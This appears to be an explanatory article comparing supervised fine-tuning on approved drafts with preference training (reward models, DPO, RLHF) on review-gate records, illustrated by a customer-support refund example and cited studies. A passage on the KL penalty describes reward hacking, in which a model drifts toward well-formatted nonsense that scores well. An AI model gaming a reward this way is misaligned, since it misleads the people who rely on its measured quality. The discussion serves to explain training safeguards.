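# Training AI models on approved and rejected outputs, compared with imitating approved outputs alone

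## Reviewed outputs and two ways to train on them

A company uses a language model to draft replies to customer support messages. An employee approves or rejects each draft, and only approved drafts are sent. This checkpoint is a review gate. It is there to stop bad replies, but it also produces records, each with a prompt (the customer's message), an output (the draft) and a verdict. After a few months the company has thousands of them.

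The company can use these records to improve the model in two broad ways. In imitation, it trains the model to write more drafts like the ones the reviewers approved, and discards the rest. In preference training, it keeps the rejected drafts as well, and trains the model to favour approved drafts over rejected ones. If reviewers reject half of what they read, imitation discards half of their verdicts. Whether this loses useful information depends on how each method works.

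### One prompt, three kinds of draft

For example, a single prompt might be a customer's message saying that a blender arrived broken and asking for a refund. The model's drafts might fall into three kinds. A complete reply confirms the refund, gives the date by which the money will arrive and explains what to do with the broken blender. A vague reply apologises and promises that someone will look into it. A wrong reply misstates the policy, for instance by saying that the company doesn't refund damaged goods.

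| Kind of draft | Share of the model's drafts | Chance of approval | Approved, per 1,000 drafts | Rejected, per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20% | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| Vague | 50% | 50% | 250 | 250 |
| Wrong | 30% | 10% | 30 | 270 |
| All drafts | 100% | 46% | 460 | 540 |

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A draft's approval probability is the chance that a reviewer approves it. None of the three probabilities is 0 or 1, because reviewers vary. A strict reviewer might reject a complete reply over its tone, and a hurried one might miss the mistake in a wrong reply. The overall approval rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.46.

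The second column describes the model, and the third describes the reviewers. Training on the records can change only the second column, because it changes the mix of drafts the model writes but not how the reviewers judge each kind.

### What a language model is, and what imitation does to it

A language model is a probability distribution over possible outputs. The percentages in the second column are probabilities from that distribution, and training changes them.

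The model defines the distribution one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

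Products like this get tiny quickly. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, gives the example of a nine-word sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If every token were equally likely at every step, the sentence would have a probability of about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹. Logarithms make such numbers manageable because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. Here each token contributes −10.37, for a total of about −93. This total is the log-probability of the output. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the output is.

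The exact wording of a long reply has a low probability, even when the model gives each token a high one. A hundred tokens at 90% each give a log-probability of about −10.5, or roughly 1 chance in 38,000. So the 20% for complete replies is the combined probability of many differently worded ones. For the arithmetic, we can still treat each kind of draft as a single output. The complete, vague and wrong replies then have log-probabilities of −1.61, −0.69 and −1.20.

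Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a set of example outputs. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average negative log-probability of the examples:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the example output for it, and $\pi(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to that output. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model gives a complete reply a probability of 20%, that reply contributes 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 40%, the contribution falls to 0.92. Patel points out that developers use the same loss when they first train a model on internet text, but here they apply it to a smaller and better set of examples. The developer can also compute the loss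 on only the reply's tokens, so that the model learns to write replies and not prompts.

Imitation is supervised fine-tuning on approved outputs. This differs slightly from the usual method. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* calls for "examples of correct responses" and adds that people often write them. An approved draft has passed review but may not be correct. In the table, 30 of the 460 approved drafts are wrong, and the model is trained to imitate them in the same way as the other 430.

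Patel discusses rejection sampling, a method closely related to imitation in which the developer has the model write several responses to a prompt, ranks them, keeps the best and fine-tunes on those. The method is attractive because picking a good response is much easier than writing one. Patel objects that it never explicitly penalises an error, even one that the discarded responses keep repeating. Wrong replies can still become less likely without appearing in the training data, because probabilities add up to one and making some replies more likely must make others less likely. But the loss has no term that depends on the rejected drafts, so a company that had deleted all 540 of them would end up with exactly the same model.

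### Preference training and the reward model

Preference training most often uses preference pairs, each consisting of an approved and a rejected output for the same prompt. For the blender message, a pair might contain a complete reply that a reviewer approved and a wrong one that a reviewer rejected. Training then raises the probability of the approved reply relative to the rejected one.

One way to do this goes through a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number as a score. There is an obvious difficulty, which is that nobody has a list of correct scores to train it on. Reviewers only supply judgements about which output is better. The solution is to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. If $r_w$ is the score of the preferred output and $r_l$ the score of the other, the reward model's predicted chance that a person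 prefers the first is

$$\sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a 2.2-point lead to 90%. The loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the choice people made, so training raises the preferred output's score relative to the other's. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

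Once the developer has a reward model, they train the language model to write outputs that score well. The simplest version, which Patel builds up from the fine-tuning loss, multiplies the loss for each output by its reward. If every approved draft has a reward of 1 and every rejected draft has a reward of 0, this is the same as imitation. If the rejected drafts have a reward of −1 instead, each one produces a negative gradient, an update that lowers its probability. The reward model gives graded scores rather than just these two values, and it can also score drafts that no person has read. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

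### Measuring how far a model has moved

A reply can get a high score from a reward model without being good. Patel gives a deliberately exaggerated example in which a reward model is trained only on pairs of good responses, where the preferred one has tidier formatting. The reward model learns to score formatting, because nothing in its data required it to distinguish sense from nonsense. A language model trained against those scores can drift towards well-formatted nonsense. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without an improvement in what it was supposed to measure.

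The standard precaution is to stop the model from moving too far from where it began. The developer keeps a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model, and measures the distance from it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The formula averages the log of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, weighting each output by its probability under the new model. The result is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

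Some numbers for the blender prompt, where the reference model writes complete, vague and wrong replies 20%, 50% and 30% of the time:

- A model that has shifted ten points from wrong to complete, so that it writes them 30%, 50% and 20% of the time, has a KL divergence of 0.04.
- A model that always writes the complete reply has a KL divergence of 1.61.
- A model that always writes the wrong reply has a KL divergence of 1.20.

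The last of these is by far the worst model, but it has moved less than the one that is always complete, because the reference model wrote wrong replies more often than complete ones. KL divergence measures distance from the reference model, not quality, so developers use it alongside a reward. They typically train the model to maximise the reward minus the KL divergence times a coefficient, beta. A lower beta penalises divergence less, so the model moves further. The imitation loss has no such term, although a developer can still compute the KL divergence afterwards to see how far imitation has moved the model.

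### InstructGPT and the models rated 7 out of 7

The best-known early use of both ideas was in OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but did not reliably follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations, meaning examples of the desired output. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. Ranking was an efficient way to collect these, because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. Finally, the researchers used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the fine-tuned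 model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. They penalised it for moving away from the demonstration-trained model, which served as the reference. This procedure is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and to the version that had learned from demonstrations alone about 73% of the time. The second figure does not show that preference training beats imitation in the sense used here, because the demonstration-only model had imitated people rather than approved model outputs. It had also learned from less human data, since its training did not use the rankings in any form. Contractors agreed with one another's rankings about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had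 learned from about 72% of the time.

The models OpenAI released to customers were trained slightly differently. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the same demonstrations and rankings, but a footnote mentioned that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later described that method in an index of its models, which an appendix to *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, using PPO with a reward model. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, draws the same contrast.

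OpenAI's training method for text-davinci-002 was close to imitating approved outputs alone. Labelers scored model outputs, and OpenAI fine-tuned only on those that scored 7 out of 7, along with some demonstrations. The match isn't exact, because of the demonstrations and because 7 out of 7 is presumably a stricter standard than most review processes use.

People suggested comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 to learn about the two methods, but *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows why this is difficult. Its author had spent months attributing text-davinci-002's odd behaviour, especially its tendency to fall back on a narrow set of outputs, to RLHF, and then discovered that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model. A commenter reported that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, had told them the 7-out-of-7 outputs came from "a mix of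 previously trained models". Fine-tuning on good outputs may be enough to narrow a model, or text-davinci-002 may have copied the habits of earlier models trained with RLHF. Another commenter thought that experiments on these models would settle little, since outsiders couldn't tell what data each had learned from, and proposed training new models with different methods on known data.

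## How review records differ from demonstrations

The support company could collect human judgement about the blender message in three ways. An employee could write a good reply from scratch (a demonstration), pick the better of two drafts from the model (a requested comparison), or approve or reject a single draft, as employees already do at the review gate. Approving or rejecting a draft takes almost no extra work, because someone has to read it anyway.

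| | Demonstration | Requested comparison | Gate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | A person | Usually a model, sometimes several models | The model in use |
| Is it on-policy? | No | Only if the current model wrote both outputs | Yes, until the company changes the model |
| What kind of judgement is it? | None; the writer's text is the standard | Relative: which output is better? | Against a threshold: is this good enough to use? |
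| Does it show a right answer? | Yes, if the writer knows one | Not necessarily, as both outputs may be bad | An approval shows an acceptable answer; a rejection shows none |

Data are on-policy if they come from the current, or nearly current, version of the model being trained. Gate records are on-policy at first, so a rejected draft is a mistake the model actually makes and an approved draft is something it can already write. This means approved drafts can't show behaviour the model never produces. If it never confirmed refunds, reviewing more of its drafts wouldn't produce an example of a reply that did, but a single demonstration would. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) describes a similar trade-off for requested comparisons. Demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect but show the desired behaviour directly, while comparisons may be easier to get but give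 less direct guidance.

A comparison records which of two replies is better, but not whether either is fit to send. Someone who compares a vague reply with a wrong one will probably pick the vague one, even if neither should be sent. A reviewer who approves or rejects each reply separately would probably reject the wrong one, but may approve both a vague reply and a complete one, and the record won't show that the complete one was better. Comparisons cancel out a reviewer's general strictness, because a strict and a lenient employee may disagree about whether to send either of two drafts and still agree about which is better.

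It isn't clear whether people judge outputs more reliably by comparing them or by scoring each one separately. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier translation study in which raters agreed with each other less when they ranked two translations than when they scored translations on a 5-point scale. One translation can be more fluent and the other more faithful, which makes it hard to choose between them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found something similar with language models as judges, though this is weaker evidence about human reviewers. The models rarely called a tie when two responses were equally good, and irrelevant features affected their choices between responses more than the absolute scores they gave.

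### How much information one verdict contains

A verdict has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin flip. It carries less if one value is much more common. For an approval probability of $a$, the average information in a verdict is its entropy:

$$H(a) = -a \log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

If reviewers approve half of the drafts, each verdict carries 1 bit of information. If they approve 95%, each verdict carries 0.29 bit on average, because the company could have guessed most of the verdicts in advance.

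Approval rates vary widely in practice. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. The programmers accepted 21.4% of the suggestions, so each verdict carries about 0.75 bit of information on average. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used heart-emoji reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of the messages, so the verdicts on a thousand messages carry about 11 bits in total.

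When reviewers approve 95% of outputs, each approval carries 0.07 bits of information and each rejection carries 4.3 bits, so rejections supply three quarters of the total information despite being only 5% of the records. But entropy measures how hard a verdict is to predict, and a verdict can be hard to predict simply because the reviewer was careless, so this is a weaker argument for keeping rejections than it seems.

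The blender example shows how big the difference can be. With 46% approval, a verdict carries almost exactly 1 bit. Even if the company already knew whether a draft was complete, vague or wrong, the verdict would still be uncertain by 0.73 bit on average (0.47 bit for a complete draft or a wrong one, and 1 bit for a vague one). That 0.73 bit comes from variation among reviewers, and only the remaining 0.26 bit is information about which kind of draft the reviewer was reading.

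A demonstration contains far more information than a verdict. The hundred-token reply from the previous section, with its probability of 1 in 38,000, would supply about 15 bits as a demonstration, and an employee's own wording would usually supply more because the model would assign it a lower probability. Many of these bits concern arbitrary choices, such as "sorry" instead of "apologies", so the count doesn't mean that one demonstration is worth fifteen verdicts. Still, the demonstration includes the refund date and the instructions for the broken blender, which a rejection of a vague draft doesn't provide.

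### Making pairs when the gate sees one draft

A review gate usually receives one draft per prompt, so it produces no preference pairs. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how this affected an open-source project that trained a code-completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions. The developers could not use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each output relative to others for the same prompt, because every request had one response and one verdict. They instead used a version of PPO that works with single outputs.

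The most direct way to get pairs is to have the model write a second draft and have the reviewer judge both. The verdicts differ if the reviewer approves the first and rejects the second, or the reverse, so the probability of getting a pair is

$$a(1-a) + (1-a)a = 2a(1-a)$$

For the blender message, with $a = 0.46$, the chance that one of two drafts is approved and the other rejected is about 50%, so the company needs about four reviews for each pair. At 95% approval, the chance is 9.5%, and each pair takes about 21 reviews. Not all the pairs reflect the preference the company wants the model to learn. In the blender example, about 65% have the better kind of draft on the approved side, 5% have it on the rejected side, and the other 30% contain two drafts of the same kind, such as two vague replies that the reviewer happened to judge differently.

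A developer with a reward model can avoid the extra reviews. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a common procedure in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a pair. The paper cites earlier work which found that five responses per prompt are enough for substantial gains. However, the preferences come from the reward model, and no reviewer has checked them.

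Redrafts are another source of pairs. After a rejection, the company may ask the model to try again, and an approved second attempt can be paired with the rejected first. This takes little extra work because someone has to answer the customer anyway. It also relies on an assumption, which *UPSHIFT* (2026) states for chat users, that the response after a user's correction is better on average. A particular response may not be better if the model misunderstands the correction, the user's goals have changed, or the follow-up is a new step in the task rather than a revision. The two drafts may also have answered different prompts. If the reviewer wrote "mention the refund date" and the model then did so, only the approved draft answered a prompt that contained that instruction. Training on the pair under the original prompt is reasonable if the company wants refund dates in every such reply,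 but not if the instruction applied to one unusual customer.

The reviewer may also fix the draft by hand, in which case the edited version becomes the approved output in the pair and the original draft becomes the rejected one. Berger and colleagues argue that such preferences are reliable because the editor writes the second text specifically to improve on the first, whereas a person making an ordinary comparison has to choose between two texts they were given.

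### Easy prompts and hard prompts

The choice of method also affects which prompts end up in the training data. Suppose the company has 100 easy prompts, for which reviewers approve 90% of the model's drafts, and 100 hard ones, for which they approve 10%. The table shows what the company collects from each group, assuming that drafts for the same prompt are independent and that reviewers edit every draft they would otherwise reject.

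| What the company keeps | From 100 easy prompts | From 100 hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drafts, one draft per prompt | 90 | 10 |
| Pairs from two reviewed drafts per prompt | 18 | 18 |
| Pairs from a rejected draft and one approved redraft | 9 | 9 |
| Pairs from a rejected draft and its edited version | 10 | 90 |

If the model imitated only the approved drafts, 90% of its training examples would come from prompts it already handles well. Pairing an approved draft with a rejected draft for the same prompt gives the easy and hard prompts equal weight. With two reviewed drafts per prompt, the chance of getting such a pair is $2a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the approval rate, and this is 18% whether $a$ is 90% or 10%. However, most prompts don't produce a pair. Of the 100 easy prompts, 81 have two approved drafts and one has two rejected drafts, and these numbers are reversed for the 100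 hard prompts. The company therefore gets only 36 pairs from 400 reviews.

If the company instead imitated every approved draft from those 400 reviews, it would have 180 easy examples and 20 hard ones. The pairs include 18 of the hard examples, so on the approved side they differ mainly by leaving out 162 of the easy ones. A developer could get a similar balance in imitation by giving each hard example nine times the weight, but would need to know which prompts are hard, and a single verdict doesn't reliably show that. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* estimates difficulty from the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. A company with only verdicts could use the approval rate for a whole category of messages, such as customs disputes.

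These two groups get equal weight, but not all prompts do. Two drafts are most likely to get a mixed verdict when the approval rate is 50%, so prompts of middling difficulty contribute the most pairs. If the model gets a prompt right one time in a hundred, two drafts yield a pair only 2% of the time. But the reviewer would correct 99 of every 100 such drafts, so edits supply the most examples on the prompts the model fails most often.

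A developer with plenty of approved and rejected drafts but few pairs could match an approved draft for one prompt with a rejected draft for another, but a reward model could then predict most pairs correctly without learning what makes a good reply. In the example, 90% of approved drafts answer easy prompts and 90% of rejected drafts answer hard ones. If the drafts are paired at random, 81% of pairs combine an approved answer to an easy prompt with a rejected answer to a hard one, and only 1% do the reverse. Suppose the easy prompts are about password resets, which need two sentences, and the hard ones are about customs charges, which need ten. The reward model could learn to favour short replies, even to questions about customs.

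Pairs from the same prompt avoid this. We can write the score of an output as $d(x) + q(x, y)$, where $d(x)$ measures how easy the prompt is and $q(x, y)$ measures how good the output is for that prompt. Within a pair, the difference between the scores is

$$[d(x) + q(x, y_w)] - [d(x) + q(x, y_l)] = q(x, y_w) - q(x, y_l)$$

and the prompt's difficulty drops out, so it has no effect on the predicted preference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. With two different prompts, $d(x_1) - d(x_2)$ remains in the comparison, and it may be much larger than the difference in quality.

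There is evidence for comparing responses across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this with two datasets, six base models and three ways to train a reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt ones. The advantage was greatest when the responses to a single prompt were all of similar quality, and it shrank as they became more varied. But the labels in that work directly compared two prompt-and-response pairs. A gate judges each response separately, so nobody has decided whether the approved password reply was better than the rejected customs reply. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) adds that cross-prompt comparison requires a single reward scale for answers to different prompts. Such a scale might exist for two wordings of the same question, but it seems much less likely for a password reset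 and a customs dispute when reviewers expect different things from each.

### What models learn from edits

An edit combines features of all three kinds of record. The edited text shows an acceptable answer, as a demonstration does, and forms a pair with the original draft. The edit also shows where the fault was. If the reviewer changes only the refund date, a developer can see that the greeting was fine. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023) uses this information by aligning each model-written summary with the user's edited version, token by token. Training then treats the tokens the user removed differently from those the user kept or added, whereas a verdict on the whole summary would treat them all alike.

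Berger and colleagues tested edits by human translators. They had about 7,000 English-to-German and 9,300 English-to-Russian examples, each with a machine translation and a translator's corrected version, and trained a language model in several ways. They scored the results with automatic quality metrics, one of which gave the following numbers out of 100:

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
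| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited versions | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference training on the pairs | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 97.5 | 94.4 |

The preference method was IPO, which is related to DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs. The starting model was already competent at German, and fine-tuning and preference training helped about equally there. In Russian, it often translated its instructions instead of the text it was given. Preference training made the model rank the edited version above the original, but both could remain unlikely compared with what it actually wrote. Fine-tuning made the edited versions likely in absolute terms, and preference training afterwards added a little more.

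Translators left 56.7% of the Russian machine translations unchanged, compared with 6.4% of the German ones. An unchanged text is in effect an approval, so it can be used for fine-tuning, but it doesn't provide the two different outputs that preference training compares.

Edits also become less useful as models improve, because an editor starts from a particular model's draft and keeps much of it. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Amazon, where translators had corrected an older system's output and developers wanted to use those corrections to improve a newer, stronger model. The corrected English-to-Hindi translations were closer to the old system's drafts than to the new model's in 55% of cases, and closer to the new model's in 24%. They were better than the new model's output in some respects, mainly style, but worse in most others.

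Neither standard method did much to raise the share of translations that passed all seven of the developers' quality checks. Fine-tuning on the corrected versions raised it by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the noise. A purpose-built loss raised it by 14.9 points. That loss tends to lower the probability of the old draft and, to a lesser extent, its correction. It also penalises any fall in the probability of the new model's own output and limits how much the predictions for individual tokens can change. Professional translators who checked a sample found a gain of 13.8 points, so the improvement isn't just a quirk of the automated judge. However, results on the automated accuracy check got 5.4 points worse. Dhaipule and colleagues say that their method is unsuitable when the edits are uniformly better than the model's output. The company in our example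 would be in that more common situation until it upgraded its model.

Other research on edits uses simulated users, which lets researchers control how the drafts are edited. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is better to treat an edited text as a demonstration and when to pair it with the original draft as the preferred version. In theory, the answer depends on how thoroughly users edit. Fine-tuning on the edited text works well if users bring it close to ideal. If they fix only one of several problems, fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the remaining flaws, but preference training can still learn from the ways the edited text improves on the draft.

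The researchers tested this on summaries and emails, with one language model as the writer and another as the user. The user had a list of hidden preferences, such as "brief" or "second person narrative". A strong user edited for every preference on the list, while a weak user edited for a random selection of them. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user, trained models on them, and measured how much a strong user still had to change in the trained models' drafts. The numbers are edit distances relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

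| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited versions | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The theory holds up fairly well. Fine-tuning depended heavily on a thorough editor, especially for summaries, where the weak user's edits barely improved the model. DPO beat fine-tuning in both tests with weak edits. But with strong edits, DPO also won on emails, and on summaries it made the model worse than no training. Part of the reason may be technical, as the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before scoring. Combining the losses worked by far the best for summaries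 but no better than DPO for emails. I wouldn't read much into the exact sizes of these differences until someone repeats the experiment with human editors.

A developer can also learn from edits without changing the model's parameters. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, asked a language model to explain each edit as a preference in plain words, such as "bullet points, brief". For each new task, their system finds the most similar earlier tasks, summarises the preferences inferred from them and adds the summary to the prompt. Over 200 rounds, a user simulated by GPT-4 had less editing to do with this system than with the baseline methods. Users can also read and correct the inferred preferences. Real reviewers may be less consistent than the simulated user, whose preferences could always be described briefly because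 they came from a fixed list for each type of document.

Differences in length can affect any method that learns from edits, because editors often add things and the edited version is usually longer. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), one model's drafts of hospital summaries averaged 107 words, and the versions produced by simulated edits averaged 305. A model trained on such pairs could learn to include the missing clinical details or just to write three times as much. A developer would need to compare drafts of similar length to tell which had happened.

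### Faults in the labels

So far the calculations have modeled reviewers as inconsistent but attentive. In practice, reviewers give many verdicts with little regard to the text, and it matters a good deal whether these careless verdicts are approvals or rejections.

Suppose a hurried reviewer approves one draft in five without reading it and judges the rest as before. Out of 1,000 drafts for the blender message, approvals rise from 460 to 568, and wrong replies among them rise from 30 to 84. The share of wrong replies in the imitation data therefore rises from 6.5% to 14.8%. The rejections are as reliable as before, because the reviewer still reads every draft they reject.

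Review records can count ignored suggestions as rejections. In the RLinf project, the software logs a rejection if the user makes any other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Copilot also counts a suggestion as rejected when the programmer keeps typing. The programmer may have disliked the suggestion, or may have been reading documentation and never looked at it. RLinf's reported experiment used a language model as the judge, so its results don't show how much damage its logging rule does with real users.

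If one in five blender drafts expired unread and the software logged them as rejected, there would be fewer approved drafts, but in the same mix as before. The share of complete replies among the rejected drafts would rise from 3.7% to 8.9%. Imitation would lose only some data, because it ignores rejected drafts. Preference training would lower the probability of a larger number of good replies, and the consequences would depend on how the loss treats a rejected output.

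Mozannar and colleagues have some of the best evidence that verdicts depend on more than the text. They asked 21 programmers to review recordings of their own work and label what they were doing when each of about 1,100 suggestions appeared, such as thinking about new code or checking documentation. A model that predicted acceptance from the logs alone was right 61.9% of the time, and adding the programmer's activity raised this to 83.6%. Ordinary logs don't include that activity, so training attributes its effects to the code. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, presumably because a programmer can take an idea from it and type something different.

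A reviewer at the support company might likewise reject a good draft because the customer has just phoned and sorted out the refund. Han and colleagues met a related problem with heart reactions. Users seldom give hearts to a chatbot's refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised refusals that were appropriate. Filtering out such examples helped little, and they ended up relying on a separate reward for safety. At a review gate, the easiest remedy is probably to record a reason with each rejection, so that the developer can drop the rejections that concern the situation rather than the draft.

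Reviewers also have different thresholds. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), people scored single responses from 1 to 5, and each person tended towards high or low scores and rarely varied them within a session. Asking them to compare each response with the previous one didn't solve the problem, because they preferred the current one 70% of the time. In the Copilot data, Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance slightly better when their model included the programmer's identity and data from that person's earlier sessions.

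Differences in reviewers' strictness do the most harm when they coincide with differences in what the reviewers judge. If a strict employee handles all the billing questions and a lenient one handles deliveries, the model will appear to be worse at billing. If a lenient reviewer approves a vague draft and a strict one rejects a complete draft of the same reply for its tone, the worse draft can be recorded as the better one. Having the same person judge both drafts prevents this reversal, but doesn't help if that person applies the wrong standard to both.

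### Outcomes that exist only for approved drafts

The company sends only approved drafts, so it can use customers' responses to check its reviewers' approvals but not their rejections. If a customer writes back to ask when the refund will arrive, the reply was probably too vague, but the company never sees how customers would have responded to a rejected draft. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision based on how good each case looked determines which cases have an outcome.

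The approved drafts can make the model look much better than it is. Suppose complete replies resolve the customer's problem 95% of the time, vague ones 50% and wrong ones 5%. Among the 460 approved drafts, the success rate is about 65%. If a manager expected that rate to hold and removed the review gate to save money, the company would send all 1,000 drafts and the rate would fall to 45.5%.

The company could fix this by estimating success separately for each kind of draft if the reviewer relied only on information in the records. But an experienced reviewer might also use knowledge of the customer that the records lack, approving a vague reply to a patient regular and rejecting the same reply to someone who has already complained twice. The vague replies that were sent would then have a higher success rate than if all vague replies had been sent, and no amount of data on approved drafts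 would reveal the difference.

Mozannar and colleagues model how much time a code suggestion saves. The calculation needs both the time a programmer would spend editing the suggestion after accepting it and the time they would spend writing code after rejecting it, but only one of these happens for any given suggestion. They found even the time spent checking a suggestion hard to predict, so they predicted whether the programmer would accept it instead.

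They then used those predictions to decide which suggestions to hide. On past logs, their filter could hide about 25% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of the hidden ones. This check was possible only because the programmers had seen every suggestion in those logs. Once such a filter is in use, programmers don't judge the suggestions it hides, so the developer can no longer tell if it has begun to hide good ones.

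To learn about rejected drafts, the company has to collect some evidence that the gate would normally prevent. It could send a small random sample of them anyway, which might be acceptable for a slightly clumsy apology but not for a reply that misstates the refund policy. A safer option is to give a second reviewer a random sample of rejected drafts without revealing the first verdict. This shows how often reviewers disagree, but not how customers would have responded. If the company assigns messages to reviewers at random, it can also learn from their different thresholds. A lenient reviewer approves some drafts that a strict one would have rejected, and customers' responses to those drafts give some idea of what would have happened if the strict reviewer's rejected drafts had been sent.

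## What imitation and preference training each teach from the same reviews

Suppose the support company could review unlimited drafts for the blender message and train until the loss stopped falling. Each method would then end at a specific mix of complete, vague and wrong replies. That mix depends only on the model's original mix, the approval probability of each kind of draft and, for preference training, beta. Real training has less data and stops sooner, but the end point shows how strongly the reviews push the model and in which direction.

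### The target of imitation

The approved drafts are a filtered sample of the model's own writing. The reference model writes an output $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and a reviewer then approves it with probability $a(x,y)$. Multiplying these gives the chance that a random draft is an approved copy of $y$, and dividing by the overall approval rate $A(x)$ gives that output's share of the approved drafts:

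$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, a(x,y)}{A(x)}, \qquad A(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, a(x,y)$$

Complete replies make up 39% of the approved drafts (0.2 × 0.9 / 0.46), vague replies 54%, and wrong ones 7%.

Imitation moves the model to exactly this mix. With unlimited data, its loss for the prompt is

$$-\sum_y \pi_w(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x) = H(\pi_w) + D_{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi)$$

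where $H(\pi_w)$ is the entropy of the approved drafts. Training can't change the entropy, and the KL divergence reaches zero only when the model writes each output as often as it appears among the approved drafts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same result in terms of rewards. Fine-tuning on only the positively rewarded outputs fits the model to the distribution that produced the data, reweighted by reward. With a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, an output's average reward is its approval probability. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) makes the related point that filtering leaves the fine-tuning loss alone and changes the target indirectly, through the dataset.

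Reviewers would approve 63% of the imitating model's drafts, up from 46%. The size of the gain depends on how much the approval probability varies across the drafts the model already writes:

$$A_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, a(x,y)^2}{A} = A + \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{A}$$

Here $\text{Var}(a)$ is the variance, the average squared distance of $a$ from its mean. For the blender message it is 0.078, and 0.078 / 0.46 gives the gain of 17 percentage points.

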